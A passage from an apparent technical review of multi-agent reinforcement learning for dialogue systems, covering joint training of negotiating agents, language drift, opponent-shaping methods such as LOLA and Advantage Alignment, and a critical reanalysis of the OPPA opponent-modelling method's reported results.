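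Georgila and colleagues trained each pair in five stages, with the share of random acts falling from 95% to 10%. They then measured how far each agent's reward was from the ideal, in either direction, and averaged over 20 training runs. The lowest possible distance is 10, the cost of one act. After 100,000 dialogues per stage, the results were:

| Fruits of each kind | Ideal reward | Q-learning | Hill-climbing, δ = 0.2 | Hill-climbing, δ = 0.05 | WoLF |
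|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 15 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 26.5 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 60.8 | 33.4 | 46.1 | 33.9 |
| 7 | 2,100 | 95 | 56 | 187.8 | 88.6 |

Hill-climbing did better than Q-learning with four, five and six fruits, but the differences are small relative to the rewards. With four fruits, Q-learning was about 3 points further from an ideal of 1,200. With five, it was 16 to 23 points further from an ideal of 1,500, but its average distance was still only 3% of the ideal. If one apple goes to the wrong agent in one of the 20 runs, one reward changes by 300 and the other by 200, which adds 12.5 to the average distance. Two such errors would add 25, which is more than the gap with five fruits.

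With seven fruits, hill-climbing with the small step did much worse than Q-learning (187.8 against 95). Georgila and colleagues explain that the hill-climbing policy was still partly random, because a problem of this size needs more than 400,000 dialogues per stage. Even with four fruits, the agents needed about 125,000 dialogues per stage, or 625,000 in all. With longer training, Q-learning was still consistently worse than the others. The three kinds of hill-climbing did not differ significantly, so the switching rule that distinguishes WoLF brought no clear benefit.

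Exploration mattered more. Agents that chose 30% of their acts at random throughout training had not converged after 225,000 dialogues per stage with four fruits, or after 400,000 with five. A constant exploration rate is normally acceptable for a single learner, but here each agent's random acts also disturb the other's learning.

Policy hill-climbing contains no opponent model, and the average policy in WoLF averages only the agent's own behaviour. The fruit experiment therefore supports joint learning with gradual policy changes, but it does not show whether an agent should predict its counterpart. Georgila and colleagues also tested each agent only with the partner it had trained with, so they could not tell whether it had learned to negotiate in general or only to suit that partner.

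### Rivals who mishear each other

Barlier and colleagues objected that hill-climbing still treats the other speaker as a disturbance in the environment. They used a zero-sum game to test an algorithm that takes the other speaker's choices into account. Each player has a secret number from 1 to 5 and tries to guess the other's. On its turn, a player can ask whether the number is above or below some value, and the other must answer truthfully. A player earns 1 point for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the rival's score changes by the opposite amount. Players sometimes mishear, and they get a confidence score that partly indicates whether they have. A player who is unsure can ask for confirmation but loses 0.2 points for doing so. The game has 1,000 states.

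The AGPI-Q algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded dialogues. It keeps a single Q-function, which one player tries to maximize and the other to minimize. For each recorded turn, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, assuming that whoever moves next will choose the act that is best for them. It then fits a new Q-function to these totals and repeats these steps. AGPI-Q therefore assumes that the counterpart plays as well as possible, but does not estimate how any actual counterpart behaves.

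Barlier and colleagues trained Q-learning and WoLF on 500,000 dialogues each, following the schedule from the fruit experiment. They trained AGPI-Q on 75,000 dialogues generated by a mixture of random acts and a good hand-written policy. They varied the rate of mishearing from 0 to 40%. A sensible player should ask for confirmation more often as errors become more common, and only AGPI-Q learned to do so. Q-learning never learned to ask for confirmation. WoLF asked more often than the other two, but at the same rate whether or not there were errors.

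Players trained with AGPI-Q also learned when to risk a guess. A player with three possible numbers left has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, so the expected reward of a guess is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Guessing at that point is generally a bad choice, but it is a good one when the rival is certain to win on the next turn, and the trained players did guess in that case.

These results show that AGPI-Q adapted sensibly to noise, but they are weaker evidence that it wins more. Barlier and colleagues measured dialogue length and the number of confirmations, and did not have the three algorithms play against each other. AGPI-Q also had the advantage of data from a good policy. Its guarantee applies only to zero-sum games, but in most bargaining both sides can gain from a deal. Barlier and colleagues ran no experiments on their appointment-scheduling game, in which both speakers can gain.

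### Is it the system that improves, or the user?

The agents in the fruit and guessing games had no human dialogues to learn from. For tasks such as finding a restaurant, researchers can first train both speakers to imitate human conversations and then improve them together. Liu and Lane (2017) did this in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, using 1,612 conversations about restaurants in Cambridge from the public DSTC2 dataset. After each turn, both speakers received a reward equal to the progress they had just made towards the user's goal. To limit the moving-target problem, Liu and Lane froze one speaker for 100 dialogues while the other learned, and then swapped them.

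Imitation alone led to success in 35.3% of simulated dialogues. Training the system further against a fixed user raised this to about 50%, and training both speakers raised it to 61.1% with one learning algorithm and 64.7% with another. But each system was tested with the simulated user it had trained with, and joint training had improved that user too. The extra 11 to 14 points may therefore come from the user stating its wishes more clearly, which would not help a system serving real people.

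*Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) provides the data to separate these effects. It uses MultiWOZ, in which only the user knows the goal and only the system can search the database, so the two roles need different skills. The reward has three parts. The system loses points for answering a request late, the user loses points for asking questions before stating all its requirements, and both share a reward for completing the task quickly.

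A value network estimates the future total of each part of the reward separately. It estimates each speaker's own reward from that speaker's state, and the shared reward from both states. After each turn, the network calculates an advantage for each part, which is how much better the outcome was than the estimate. Each speaker then adjusts its policy using the sum of its own advantage and the shared one, so the system is not penalized when the user forgets to mention a requirement. Although the value network takes both speakers' states as input, it is used only in training and does not predict either speaker's next act, so it is not an opponent model.

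Takanobu and colleagues tested the speakers with their training partners and with rule-based partners they had not trained with. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training after imitation | With own partner | System with rule-based user | User with rule-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 84.2 | 51.7 |
| Each speaker against a fixed partner | 58.7 | 84.3 | 77.2 |
| Alternating, as in Liu and Lane | 64.6 | 82.5 | 75.5 |
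| Joint, with a single value estimate | 66.6 | 86.4 | 74.7 |
| Joint, with separate value estimates | 70.1 | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Most of the benefit of joint training seems to have gone to the simulated user. When the two speakers were tested with the partners they had trained with, the best method improved on imitation by 20.4 points. With an unfamiliar partner, the user improved by 32 points but the system by only 3.5. Alternating training left the system slightly worse with an unfamiliar user than imitation alone did. When only the user received further training, success between the two speakers rose from 49.7% to 60.2%, but when only the system did, it rose to 51.1%.

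The 3.5 points matter most to a developer who wants to deploy the system. A system trained directly with the rule-based user reached 92.1%, so joint learning did not fully replace a good simulator, at least when the test used that same simulator. Takanobu and colleagues also showed human judges pairs of transcripts from simulated conversations. On task success, the judges preferred the jointly trained speakers in 64 cases out of 100 and the speakers from alternating training in 12. The judges did not talk to the system themselves.

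*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue* (Xiao and Georgila, 2018) directly compares joint learning with training on a simulated user. The experiment used a version of the furniture task, with new preferences in every dialogue and misunderstandings 30% of the time. Two agents that had each trained with a hand-written simulated user found the best solution together in 85.6% of dialogues. Two that had trained jointly found it in 82.0%, but took about 26 acts instead of 31. Mixed pairs, with one agent of each kind, found it in 83.6%. Joint learning therefore produced agents that could negotiate with partners they had not trained with, and it did not require a simulated user. However, it did not produce better solutions where a good simulated user already existed. Two copies of the hand-written user reached 84.8%, so the learners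 had little room to improve on it.

Xiao and Georgila used ordinary Q-learning for their joint learners without serious trouble. Their agents' state was a short summary, much as in English and Heeman's experiment, whereas the state in the fruit experiment included the exact offer. Single-agent methods may work for joint learning as long as the problem stays small.

### Learning through sentences, and language drift

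Most of these agents exchanged dialogue acts, so they could not misread a sentence. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (Papangelis, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made both speakers communicate in text. The seeker wanted a restaurant and the provider recommended one. Each had one network for understanding sentences and another for writing them, both trained in advance on the DSTC2 conversations. The two policies then learned together over 20,000 dialogues, using WoLF. During training, the provider might correctly decide to give the phone number the seeker had asked for, but its writing network might produce a postcode instead.

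The jointly trained pair succeeded in 66.3% of dialogues, compared with 46.3% for a pair trained by imitation on the same kind of text. Another pair learned jointly by exchanging dialogue acts and reached only 52.6% when it had to use sentences, although its provider had succeeded 95% of the time when exchanging acts with an agenda-based simulated user. Practice with misunderstandings therefore seems to have raised success by about 14 points. Papangelis and colleagues report no results for reinforcement learning against a fixed partner, so the 20-point gain over imitation could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training both speakers.

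Joint learning carries an additional risk when the agents communicate in text. If the reward depends only on the outcome, two agents can earn it with any code they both understand. Suppose they are dividing books and hats, and one happens to write "book book" before taking the hats. If the deal earns a high reward, that agent becomes more likely to write the phrase again, and the other becomes more likely to give up the hats when it reads it. The reward does not favour the ordinary meaning of "book". This gradual departure from human usage is called language drift, and it can make the agents useless to people even while their scores keep rising.

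Lewis and colleagues held one speaker fixed, which gives up joint learning but prevents the pair from inventing a code together, since the fixed speaker keeps responding as it did after learning from people. Papangelis and colleagues let both policies learn but kept the language networks fixed, so the reward could change what a speaker decided to communicate but not how it worded it. Liu and Lane used fixed templates for the wording. Takanobu and colleagues kept to dialogue acts with set meanings, and they present their tests with rule-based partners partly as a check that the speakers had not invented a private language. They also cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela that counters drift by tying words to images.

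For language models, which have no separate component for wording, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe a customary safeguard. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's output moves away from that of the original model. For a sentence w, a common form of the penalty is

β log [π(w) / π₀(w)]

where π is the current model, π₀ is the original and β sets the strength. If a phrase goes from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the penalty is about 4.6β. A large β keeps the language close to human usage but also discourages new strategies, because the penalty applies to any change in what the model says.

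Agents can use human wording and still not converse as people do. In a dialogue that Papangelis and colleagues present as a good example, the provider asks which part of town the seeker has in mind, and the seeker replies "italian food". The provider then recommends a restaurant and the dialogue succeeds. Each sentence is ordinary English, but a person would have answered the question. To prevent such behaviour, developers would have to constrain the policies as well as the wording.

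### Shaping how the counterpart learns

Opponent shaping takes account of the other speaker's learning, which none of the joint learners so far did. It predicts how the counterpart will change its policy in response to the system's behaviour, and uses the prediction to steer that change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, LOLA.

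Let θ₁ stand for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that define the system's policy, and θ₂ for those of the counterpart. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) are the expected rewards of the two speakers. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, changes its parameters in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ means the derivatives with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. The calculation holds θ₂ fixed. LOLA instead assumes that the counterpart is about to take a naive step of its own:

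Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where η is the counterpart's step size. The system then maximises the reward it would receive after that step. If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last term measures how much the counterpart's change of policy helps or hurts the system. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the system can influence it. Foerster and colleagues substitute the formula for Δθ₂ and differentiate with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant. The result is the LOLA update:

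θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term multiplies the system's gain from a change in the counterpart's policy by the effect of the system's policy on the direction in which the counterpart learns.

A small example shows what the extra term does. Let x be how generously a buyer rewards concessions and y how readily a seller makes them. Suppose the buyer's reward is 4y − x and the seller's is (x − 1)y. A naive buyer treats y as fixed, so it lowers x because each unit reduces its reward by 1. Concessions increase the seller's reward only when x is above 1, so the seller soon stops making them. A LOLA buyer also counts the effect of x on the seller's next step. Each extra unit of x raises that step by η, which adds 4η to the buyer's reward. If η is 0.5, the buyer's net gain per unit of x is 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, so it raises x.

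The example also shows that the buyer's best choice depends on an accurate model of how the seller learns. If the seller learns with a step size of 0.1, another unit of generosity changes the buyer's reward after that step by 4 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.6, so a buyer who assumes a step size of 0.5 gives away too much. If the seller does not learn, as with a customer who negotiates only once, the buyer has no learning to influence.

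Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs listed in *LOQA* (2024), each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, naive learners mostly ended up defecting, averaging about −2 a round. LOLA learners learned to play something close to tit-for-tat, and so cooperated out of self-interest. In a tournament against other learning algorithms, LOLA earned the highest average return in this game. LOLA also led to cooperation in a simple grid world, including when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. The version with inferred policies combines a standard opponent model with a prediction of how the modelled policy will change.

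Later work found faults in LOLA's prediction. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The agents can then move away from points where both should have settled. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the part of the derivative that Foerster and colleagues dropped when they treated ∇₂V₁ as constant. Each agent then responds to where its counterpart is heading as well as trying to redirect it, and the balance between the two makes learning stable.

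The prisoner's dilemma and the grid world are far simpler than dialogue, and LOLA is hard to scale up because the term ∇₁∇₂V₂ contains a second derivative for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. For two models with a billion parameters each, the term would contain 10¹⁸ second derivatives.

### Shaping with language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues avoid these derivatives by letting the system learn from experience how its counterpart responds to training. Their method, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model. The agents play five games in a row, each with 20 rounds. One agent, the naive one, updates its policy after every game. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five and tries to maximise its total reward across them. It can therefore learn to accept a loss in one game if the naive agent's next update leads to gains that outweigh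 it. The shaper's prompt includes a count of past outcomes, so it can track how the naive agent changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive agents ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. A shaper, which trains across its counterpart's updates, earned 3.96 and limited its counterpart to 0.10. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each is safer acting alone, naive pairs averaged 1.30 each, while pairs with a shaper earned 3.96 each. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the benefit came from training across the counterpart's updates.

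The shaper led its victim in the prisoner's dilemma into a plainly bad policy, since the victim could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by always defecting. It is unclear whether a better learner would be exploited this way, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one small model. Each move was also a single letter, so the agents could not persuade or deceive each other through conversation.

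*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) came closer to negotiation. In one of its games, two players divide hats, books and balls over several rounds, each by submitting a claim. If the claims for an item exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to their claims. Suppose there are only ten hats and ten balls. Ann values each hat at 10 and each ball at 1, and Ben's values are the reverse. If Ann claims only the hats and Ben only the balls, each gets 100. If Ann claims everything while Ben still claims only the balls, she gets 105 and he gets 50. If both claim everything, each gets 55. Within a single round, a player always scores higher by claiming everything, but both score much lower when both do so than when neither does.

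Another game, Trust-and-Split, adds free-form messages. The players divide coins, and each draws a private rock-paper-scissors hand that helps determine how much the coins are worth to them. Each sends one message before making a claim, and both see the hands and claims afterwards. To divide the coins well, the players have to reveal their hands honestly and believe each other.

Piche and colleagues first trained several language models jointly with a standard method, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. All of them became greedy in all three games, the third being the prisoner's dilemma, even though language models tend to start out cooperative, having learned from human text. Greedy agents trained this way could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2025, when that model ran with little reasoning.

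Their remedy is Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that doesn't need second derivatives. It assumes that the counterpart tends to choose acts with high Q-values, so the system can influence those choices by changing what the acts are worth. Ordinary training strengthens an act in proportion to its advantage for the system, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier turns k < t

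A₂(t) is the advantage of the current turn for the counterpart, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum is positive when the interaction has recently gone better than expected for the system and negative when it has gone worse. Suppose an offer has an advantage of −0.3 for the system and 0.5 for the counterpart, and let β and γ be 1 for simplicity. If the earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight is −0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.7, and training makes the generous offer more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1.3, and training makes it less likely. The system therefore learns to be generous only when the interaction has gone well for it.

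The models trained in this way earned more together than the greedy ones and still protected themselves against greedy players. Piche and colleagues then froze one of the models and trained a naive agent against it. The naive agent moved towards cooperation rather than learning to exploit the frozen model. Training requires the counterpart's advantages, which developers can calculate if they control both agents, but not if the counterpart is a customer or another company's system. Once trained, the model needs only its own observations.

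The agents of Weis and colleagues, described earlier, cooperated without a shaping term, but a newcomer could exploit them. Trust-and-Split is the only one of these shaping experiments with free-form messages, and each player sends just one per round. No one has yet tested whether shaping works in a long negotiation, where a counterpart can bluff, concede or leave at any turn.

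## Experiments that add a prediction of the counterpart's next act

A dialogue system can use an opponent model to predict the counterpart's next act and give the prediction to its policy before the policy chooses its own act. This works even if the counterpart doesn't learn, so experimenters can use a fixed partner and compare the same system with and without the predictor. The fullest test of the idea in dialogue is OPPA, a method that built on earlier work with games.

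### Opponent features in a Q-network

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, whose soccer experiment came up earlier, built their opponent model into a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. One part of the network processes the state. Another processes features of the opponent that the researchers chose by hand, such as how often it has approached each goal and what it did last. They joined the parts in two ways. One design places their outputs side by side and calculates the Q-values from both. The other is a mixture of experts, in which several sub-networks each estimate the Q-values from the state, and the opponent's features set the weight w of each estimate:

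Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

If the features suggest an attacking opponent, a sub-network that has come to specialise in attackers gets most of the weight.

Neither design has to predict the opponent's next action, so the researchers added that as a second task to see whether it would help. The Q-values do not depend on the prediction, but learning to make it changes the internal features that both tasks share. In soccer the effect was small and went in opposite directions for the two designs. It was larger in quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players may interrupt a question to answer it, gaining 10 points if right and losing 5 if wrong. The opponents were recorded human players. Without the added task, a plain Q-network averaged 0.95 points, the side-by-side design 1.04 and the mixture 1.29. Learning to predict when the opponent would answer raised the side-by-side design to 1.34 but lowered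 the mixture to 1.00.

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues concluded that explicit modelling brought only limited improvement. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, called these results "a mixed bag". Another worried that scores still fluctuated a lot late in training, so some differences between designs may be due to chance.

The new designs' advantage over the plain network has a simpler explanation than prediction. Unlike the plain network, they received the opponent's record, including how early that player usually answers. OPPA's predictor gets no such extra information, because it works from the same state as the policy.

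### How OPPA chooses an act

Zhang and colleagues feed the prediction directly to the policy. This creates a circular problem: the system needs the reply in order to choose its act, but the reply depends on the act. OPPA (short for "opposite agent awareness") gets round it by drafting an act first. Write û for the predicted reply, π̂ for the estimate of the counterpart's policy, and E for a table that turns each possible reply into a list of numbers. "Argmax" means the act with the highest value. On each turn, the system does the following:

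1. It fills the slot for the predicted reply with a neutral act u₀, such as a greeting or thanks, and picks a draft: â = argmax Q([s, E(u₀)], a).
2. It predicts the reply to the draft: û = π̂(s, â).
3. It replaces the neutral act with the prediction: ŝ = [s, E(û)].
4. It picks the act to perform, using the same Q-network: a = argmax Q(ŝ, a′).

In an example with invented values, a traveller wants a four-star hotel in the centre of Cambridge for three people from Monday, but has not yet said how many nights. With the neutral act in the state, the Q-network gives request(stay) a value of 60 and recommend(name) 55, so the draft action is to ask how long the stay will be. The predictor estimates that the traveller would answer by asking which hotel it is, request(name). With that prediction in the state, recommend(name) rises to 66 and request(stay) falls to 52. The system therefore names a hotel,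 and the traveller accepts it and asks for five nights.

In this example, the system predicts the reply to a question that it never asked. OPPA makes only one prediction, of the reply to its draft act, and uses it to value every act. Zhang and colleagues liken their idea to a chess player considering the other side's reactions, but a chess player would compare the likely replies to several moves.

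The predictor is a small two-layer network. The April 2020 preprint did not specify whether the policy received a probability for every reply or only the most likely one. In the version published that December, Zhang and colleagues specify a single label, which leaves out the reply's predicted probability. With the rewards from the earlier booking example, asking for the number of nights is worth about 74 if the traveller is certain to answer, but only about 22 if the traveller gives up 45% of the time. The policy would receive the same label in both cases, because an answer is still the most likely reply.

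Early in training the drafts may be poor, and a prediction of the reply to a poor draft is of little use. OPPA therefore has a regularisation term, a penalty that pulls the draft towards the act the system finally chooses:

L₂ = −β Σ aₜ log âₜ

Here aₜ is the act chosen on turn t, and âₜ is the probability that the drafting step gave to that act. If the drafting step had given recommend(name) a probability of 0.4, that turn would add 0.92β to the penalty, compared with 0.11β at a probability of 0.9. The coefficient β shrinks after each round of training, so drafts can differ more freely later on. The system minimises L₁ + λL₂, where L₁ is the usual squared error of the Q-values and λ is a weight. The paper doesn't explain how the Q-values become probabilities. The preprint gave each term its own weight, which differs only in overall scale, and every reported result is the same in the two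 versions.

The better the penalty works, the less the prediction affects what the system does. When the draft and the final act agree, the prediction has not changed the system's choice, because the neutral act led to the same choice.

### Booking for a simulated traveller

In the cooperative test, OPPA exchanged dialogue acts with a rule-based simulated user whose goals came from MultiWOZ. A dialogue succeeded if the system gave the user all the requested information and every booking met the user's requirements.

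| System | Success (%) | Bookings matching the goal (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network without a predictor | 51.7 | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| Deep Dyna-Q | 62.7 | 63.1 | 9.3 |
| OPPA without the regularisation term | 75.2 | 77.2 | 8.2 |
| OPPA | 81.6 | 79.6 | 8.5 |

The rise from 51.7% to 75.2% is the best available estimate of what the drafting and predicting steps contributed. The regularisation term added 6.4 points. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per system, with no range over training runs, but a 23.5-point gap is probably too large to be noise. Deep Dyna-Q, which predicts the user's replies only to generate practice dialogues, gained less than half as much.

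OPPA also beat the 75.0% that the human clerks in the corpus achieved. But Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), who reported the same human figure in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, suggested that it was low because the people playing travellers had forgotten to ask for some of the information in their goals. The clerks got 95.3% of bookings right, far more than OPPA.

The same study also casts doubt on whether the predictor was necessary. It used the same corpus, measures and kind of simulator as the OPPA experiment, and the set-ups seem to match closely, since PPO, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 59.1% of dialogues in the study and 59.0% in the OPPA experiment. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang kept PPO's policy and changed only its reward. They trained a second network to distinguish human clerks' acts from the system's, and after each turn it rewarded the system for acting like a clerk. Success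 rose to 86.5%, five points above OPPA, with no opponent model. When the system received the same learned rewards only at the end of the dialogue, success was 76.4%. The OPPA paper cites this study and shares an author with it, Minlie Huang, but leaves its method out of the comparison.

If a policy can reach 86.5% from the state alone, the state contains most of what a system needs to know about this simulated traveller. The plain Q-network then seems to have reached only 51.7% because it failed to learn from the state, not because it lacked information.

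Results of this kind also depend heavily on the simulator. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang repeated their experiment with a simulated user learned from data. This simulated user sometimes gave unreasonable replies, and every method fell below 20%. OPPA's booking test used only the rule-based simulator.

### Bargaining with fixed negotiators

Zhang and colleagues ran the competitive test on the Deal or No Deal task. OPPA chose dialogue acts, and a separate network trained on human negotiations put them into words. OPPA negotiated with four fixed models. One was trained to imitate people, and another was also trained with reinforcement learning. The other two were versions of these that chose what to say using rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the dialogue.

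Against the strongest partner, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts, OPPA scored 6.7 points to the partner's 6.0. Without the predictor, it scored 5.7 to the partner's 5.8. The predictor also raised OPPA's score by 0.6 points against both the imitator and the negotiator that used only reinforcement learning, and by 0.3 against the negotiator that used only rollouts.

These comparisons between versions of OPPA are more informative than its wins over other systems, most of which choose their sentences word by word. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, showed how much it helps to decide what to say before how to say it. Their network first chose one of 50 learned message categories and then wrote a sentence to fit. Without reinforcement learning or rollouts, it averaged 6.75 against a word-by-word negotiator, while a copy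 of that negotiator averaged 5.33. OPPA separates these decisions in a similar way with or without its predictor, so the separation cannot explain the difference between the two versions.

The reported averages seem inconsistent with the agreement rates. Lewis and colleagues, who designed the task, gave both sides zero when they failed to agree. Under that rule, the average over all negotiations equals the average over successful ones times the agreement rate. OPPA's averages against the strongest partner were 6.7 over all negotiations and 7.2 over successful ones, which implies an agreement rate of 93%, but the reported rate is 78.2%. Other systems' results against this partner have the same problem, as the last column shows.

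| System facing the strongest partner | Reported average, all | Average, agreed only | Agreement rate (%) | Average if failures score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the partner | 5.9 | 6.4 | 67.5 | 4.3 |
| Yarats and Lewis's system | 6.5 | 7.0 | 66.1 | 4.6 |
| OPPA without the predictor | 5.7 | 6.5 | 73.7 | 4.8 |
| OPPA without the regularisation term | 6.5 | 7.1 | 78.0 | 5.5 |
| OPPA | 6.7 | 7.2 | 78.2 | 5.6 |

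The OPPA paper doesn't state how it scored failures, only that it followed Lewis and colleagues in its choice of measures. It repeats their four negotiators' scores against the imitator, which are consistent with failures scoring zero, but many of its new results are not. For the reported figures to be consistent, a failed negotiation with the strongest partner would have to be worth about 4.9 points to OPPA and 3.8 to the partner. One possible cause is the network that infers who gets what from each finished dialogue. If the experimenters credited each side with the share in its own answer, even when the two sides' answers conflicted, failures would earn points. The agreement rates could also come from a different set of runs than the scores.

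OPPA still scores higher with the predictor when failures count as zero, averaging 5.6 with it and 4.8 without it. This correction narrows the gap from 1.0 to 0.8. About 0.5 points of the 0.8 come from better terms and 0.3 from reaching more deals. The correction changes OPPA's lead over Yarats and Lewis's system more, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0.

### What the predictor could have contributed

Zhang and colleagues take the difference between OPPA with and without the predictor as direct evidence that modelling the counterpart helps. But OPPA calculates its prediction from the state s alone, because the draft depends only on s and the predicted reply depends only on s and the draft. The best possible policy is therefore no better with the predictor than without it, and any gain has to come from how well the system learns.

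Pretraining is one likely source of the information the predictor adds. Before reinforcement learning begins, the predictor is trained on how people in the corpus replied to each kind of act. The Q-network is also pretrained on the corpus, by imitation, but it learns only what the system's side did. The predictor therefore adds knowledge of how people in general respond, though not of how the particular person in the conversation does. It is unclear whether the plain Q-network had the same pretraining as OPPA. The OPPA paper describes pretraining only for "our proposed model", whereas Takanobu, Zhu and Huang gave every method five rounds of imitation learning to make their comparison fair.

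The prediction may also make learning easier. Suppose a traveller who has just heard a hotel's name usually asks for its phone number. A plain Q-network has to learn from rewards alone which combination of details in the state makes it worth giving the number. A network that is also given the predicted act, request(phone), only has to learn how to respond to that one label. This would help most when learning is hard, and OPPA's settings may have made it hard. The Q-network learned from a memory of only 500 past turns, or around 50 dialogues. If the plain network had the same small memory, this may explain part of its poor result.

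Finally, OPPA has an extra network and runs the Q-network twice on each turn, so it may benefit from more parameters or more computation. A few control experiments could separate these explanations:

- Replace the predicted label with a random one, which would show whether its content matters.
- Train an extra network of the same size without teaching it to predict replies, which would test the effect of size.
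- Have the network learn to predict replies but hide the prediction from the policy, as He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues did, which would test the effect of the training signal.
- Ask the simulator for its actual reply to the draft and feed that to the policy, which would show how much a perfect prediction is worth.

The paper contains none of these experiments. It also doesn't report how often the predictor was right, although it concludes that a "reliable model" of the counterpart is possible.

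The predictor may not have been very accurate. The algorithm as printed updates only the Q-network during reinforcement learning, so the predictor keeps whatever it learned from human conversations, even when the counterpart is a rule-based program. In the bargaining test, it should have predicted the imitator best, because the imitator learned only from the same human dialogues. It should have been worse at predicting the strongest partner, whose behaviour had moved furthest from the human examples. Yet the predictor brought a gain of 0.6 against the imitator and 1.0 against the strongest partner. OPPA had less room to improve against the imitator, since it already scored 8.2 out of 10 without the predictor, but this is not the pattern to expect if accurate prediction produced the gain.

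The experiments also do not test whether OPPA can handle a counterpart whose policy changes, since neither the simulated user nor the negotiators learned. An opponent model is least necessary when the counterpart's policy is fixed. OPPA's predictions change during a conversation, but the algorithm as printed gives the predictor no way to learn from one conversation to the next.

No one seems to have independently replicated OPPA, and the paper does not link to any code. A trial with human negotiators did not include the version without the predictor, so it does not show what the predictor contributes.

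### Predicting replies with language models

A language model can write several possible messages and predict the reply to each, so it needs no neutral act. *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiations adapted from SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations. In one, the agent tries to borrow $40 from a friend who is secretly saving for a large purchase. The agent writes five candidate messages, and a second model predicts the friend's reply to each. The agent then rates the predicted outcomes from 1 to 10 and sends the message with the highest rating. Another language model plays the friend.

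The experiment includes the control that OPPA lacked. One version of the agent saw the partner's actual reply to each candidate before choosing, and the scores below are fractions of that agent's score. The untrained predictor relied on general knowledge, the fine-tuned predictor had trained on earlier conversations, and the retrieval predictor looked up similar moments in those conversations.

| Agent and predictor | No prediction | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Retrieval |
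|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

For the largest model, knowing the next reply would raise the reward by only about 4%. Llama had much more to gain, but nearly all of its improvement came with the untrained predictor. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from writing five messages and thinking about each, rather than from anything Llama learned about the partner. An agent that rated five messages without predicting replies would have tested this directly, but the agent without predictions just chose one message.

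More accurate predictions didn't reliably lead to better negotiation. A judging model rated the retrieval predictions as closer to the real replies than the fine-tuned ones for all four models, but they never led to a higher reward. When the largest model's prompt contained five random examples, its accuracy rating fell only from 4.73 to 4.62 out of 10, but its reward fell from 0.96 to 0.64. Predictions could also lower scores in Chameleon, a game in which the agent must give a clue without revealing a secret word. Llama scored 0.17 without predictions and −0.52 with the fine-tuned predictor.

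Flaws in the accuracy ratings may partly explain this. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which also has models predict the next response from a user or software tool, warns that judging models can give high scores to meaningless predictions. Ashok and colleagues chose a judging model because two automatic measures of text similarity had given nearly the same scores to predictors that led to very different results.

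Some recent work still doesn't give the policy the prediction as input. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a simulator used during training tracks how the user's thoughts and feelings change. The policy receives only the dialogue history and the task information available to its role, and uses them to pick a strategy and then a sentence. This is closer to Deep Dyna-Q than to OPPA.

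### Testing the forecast itself

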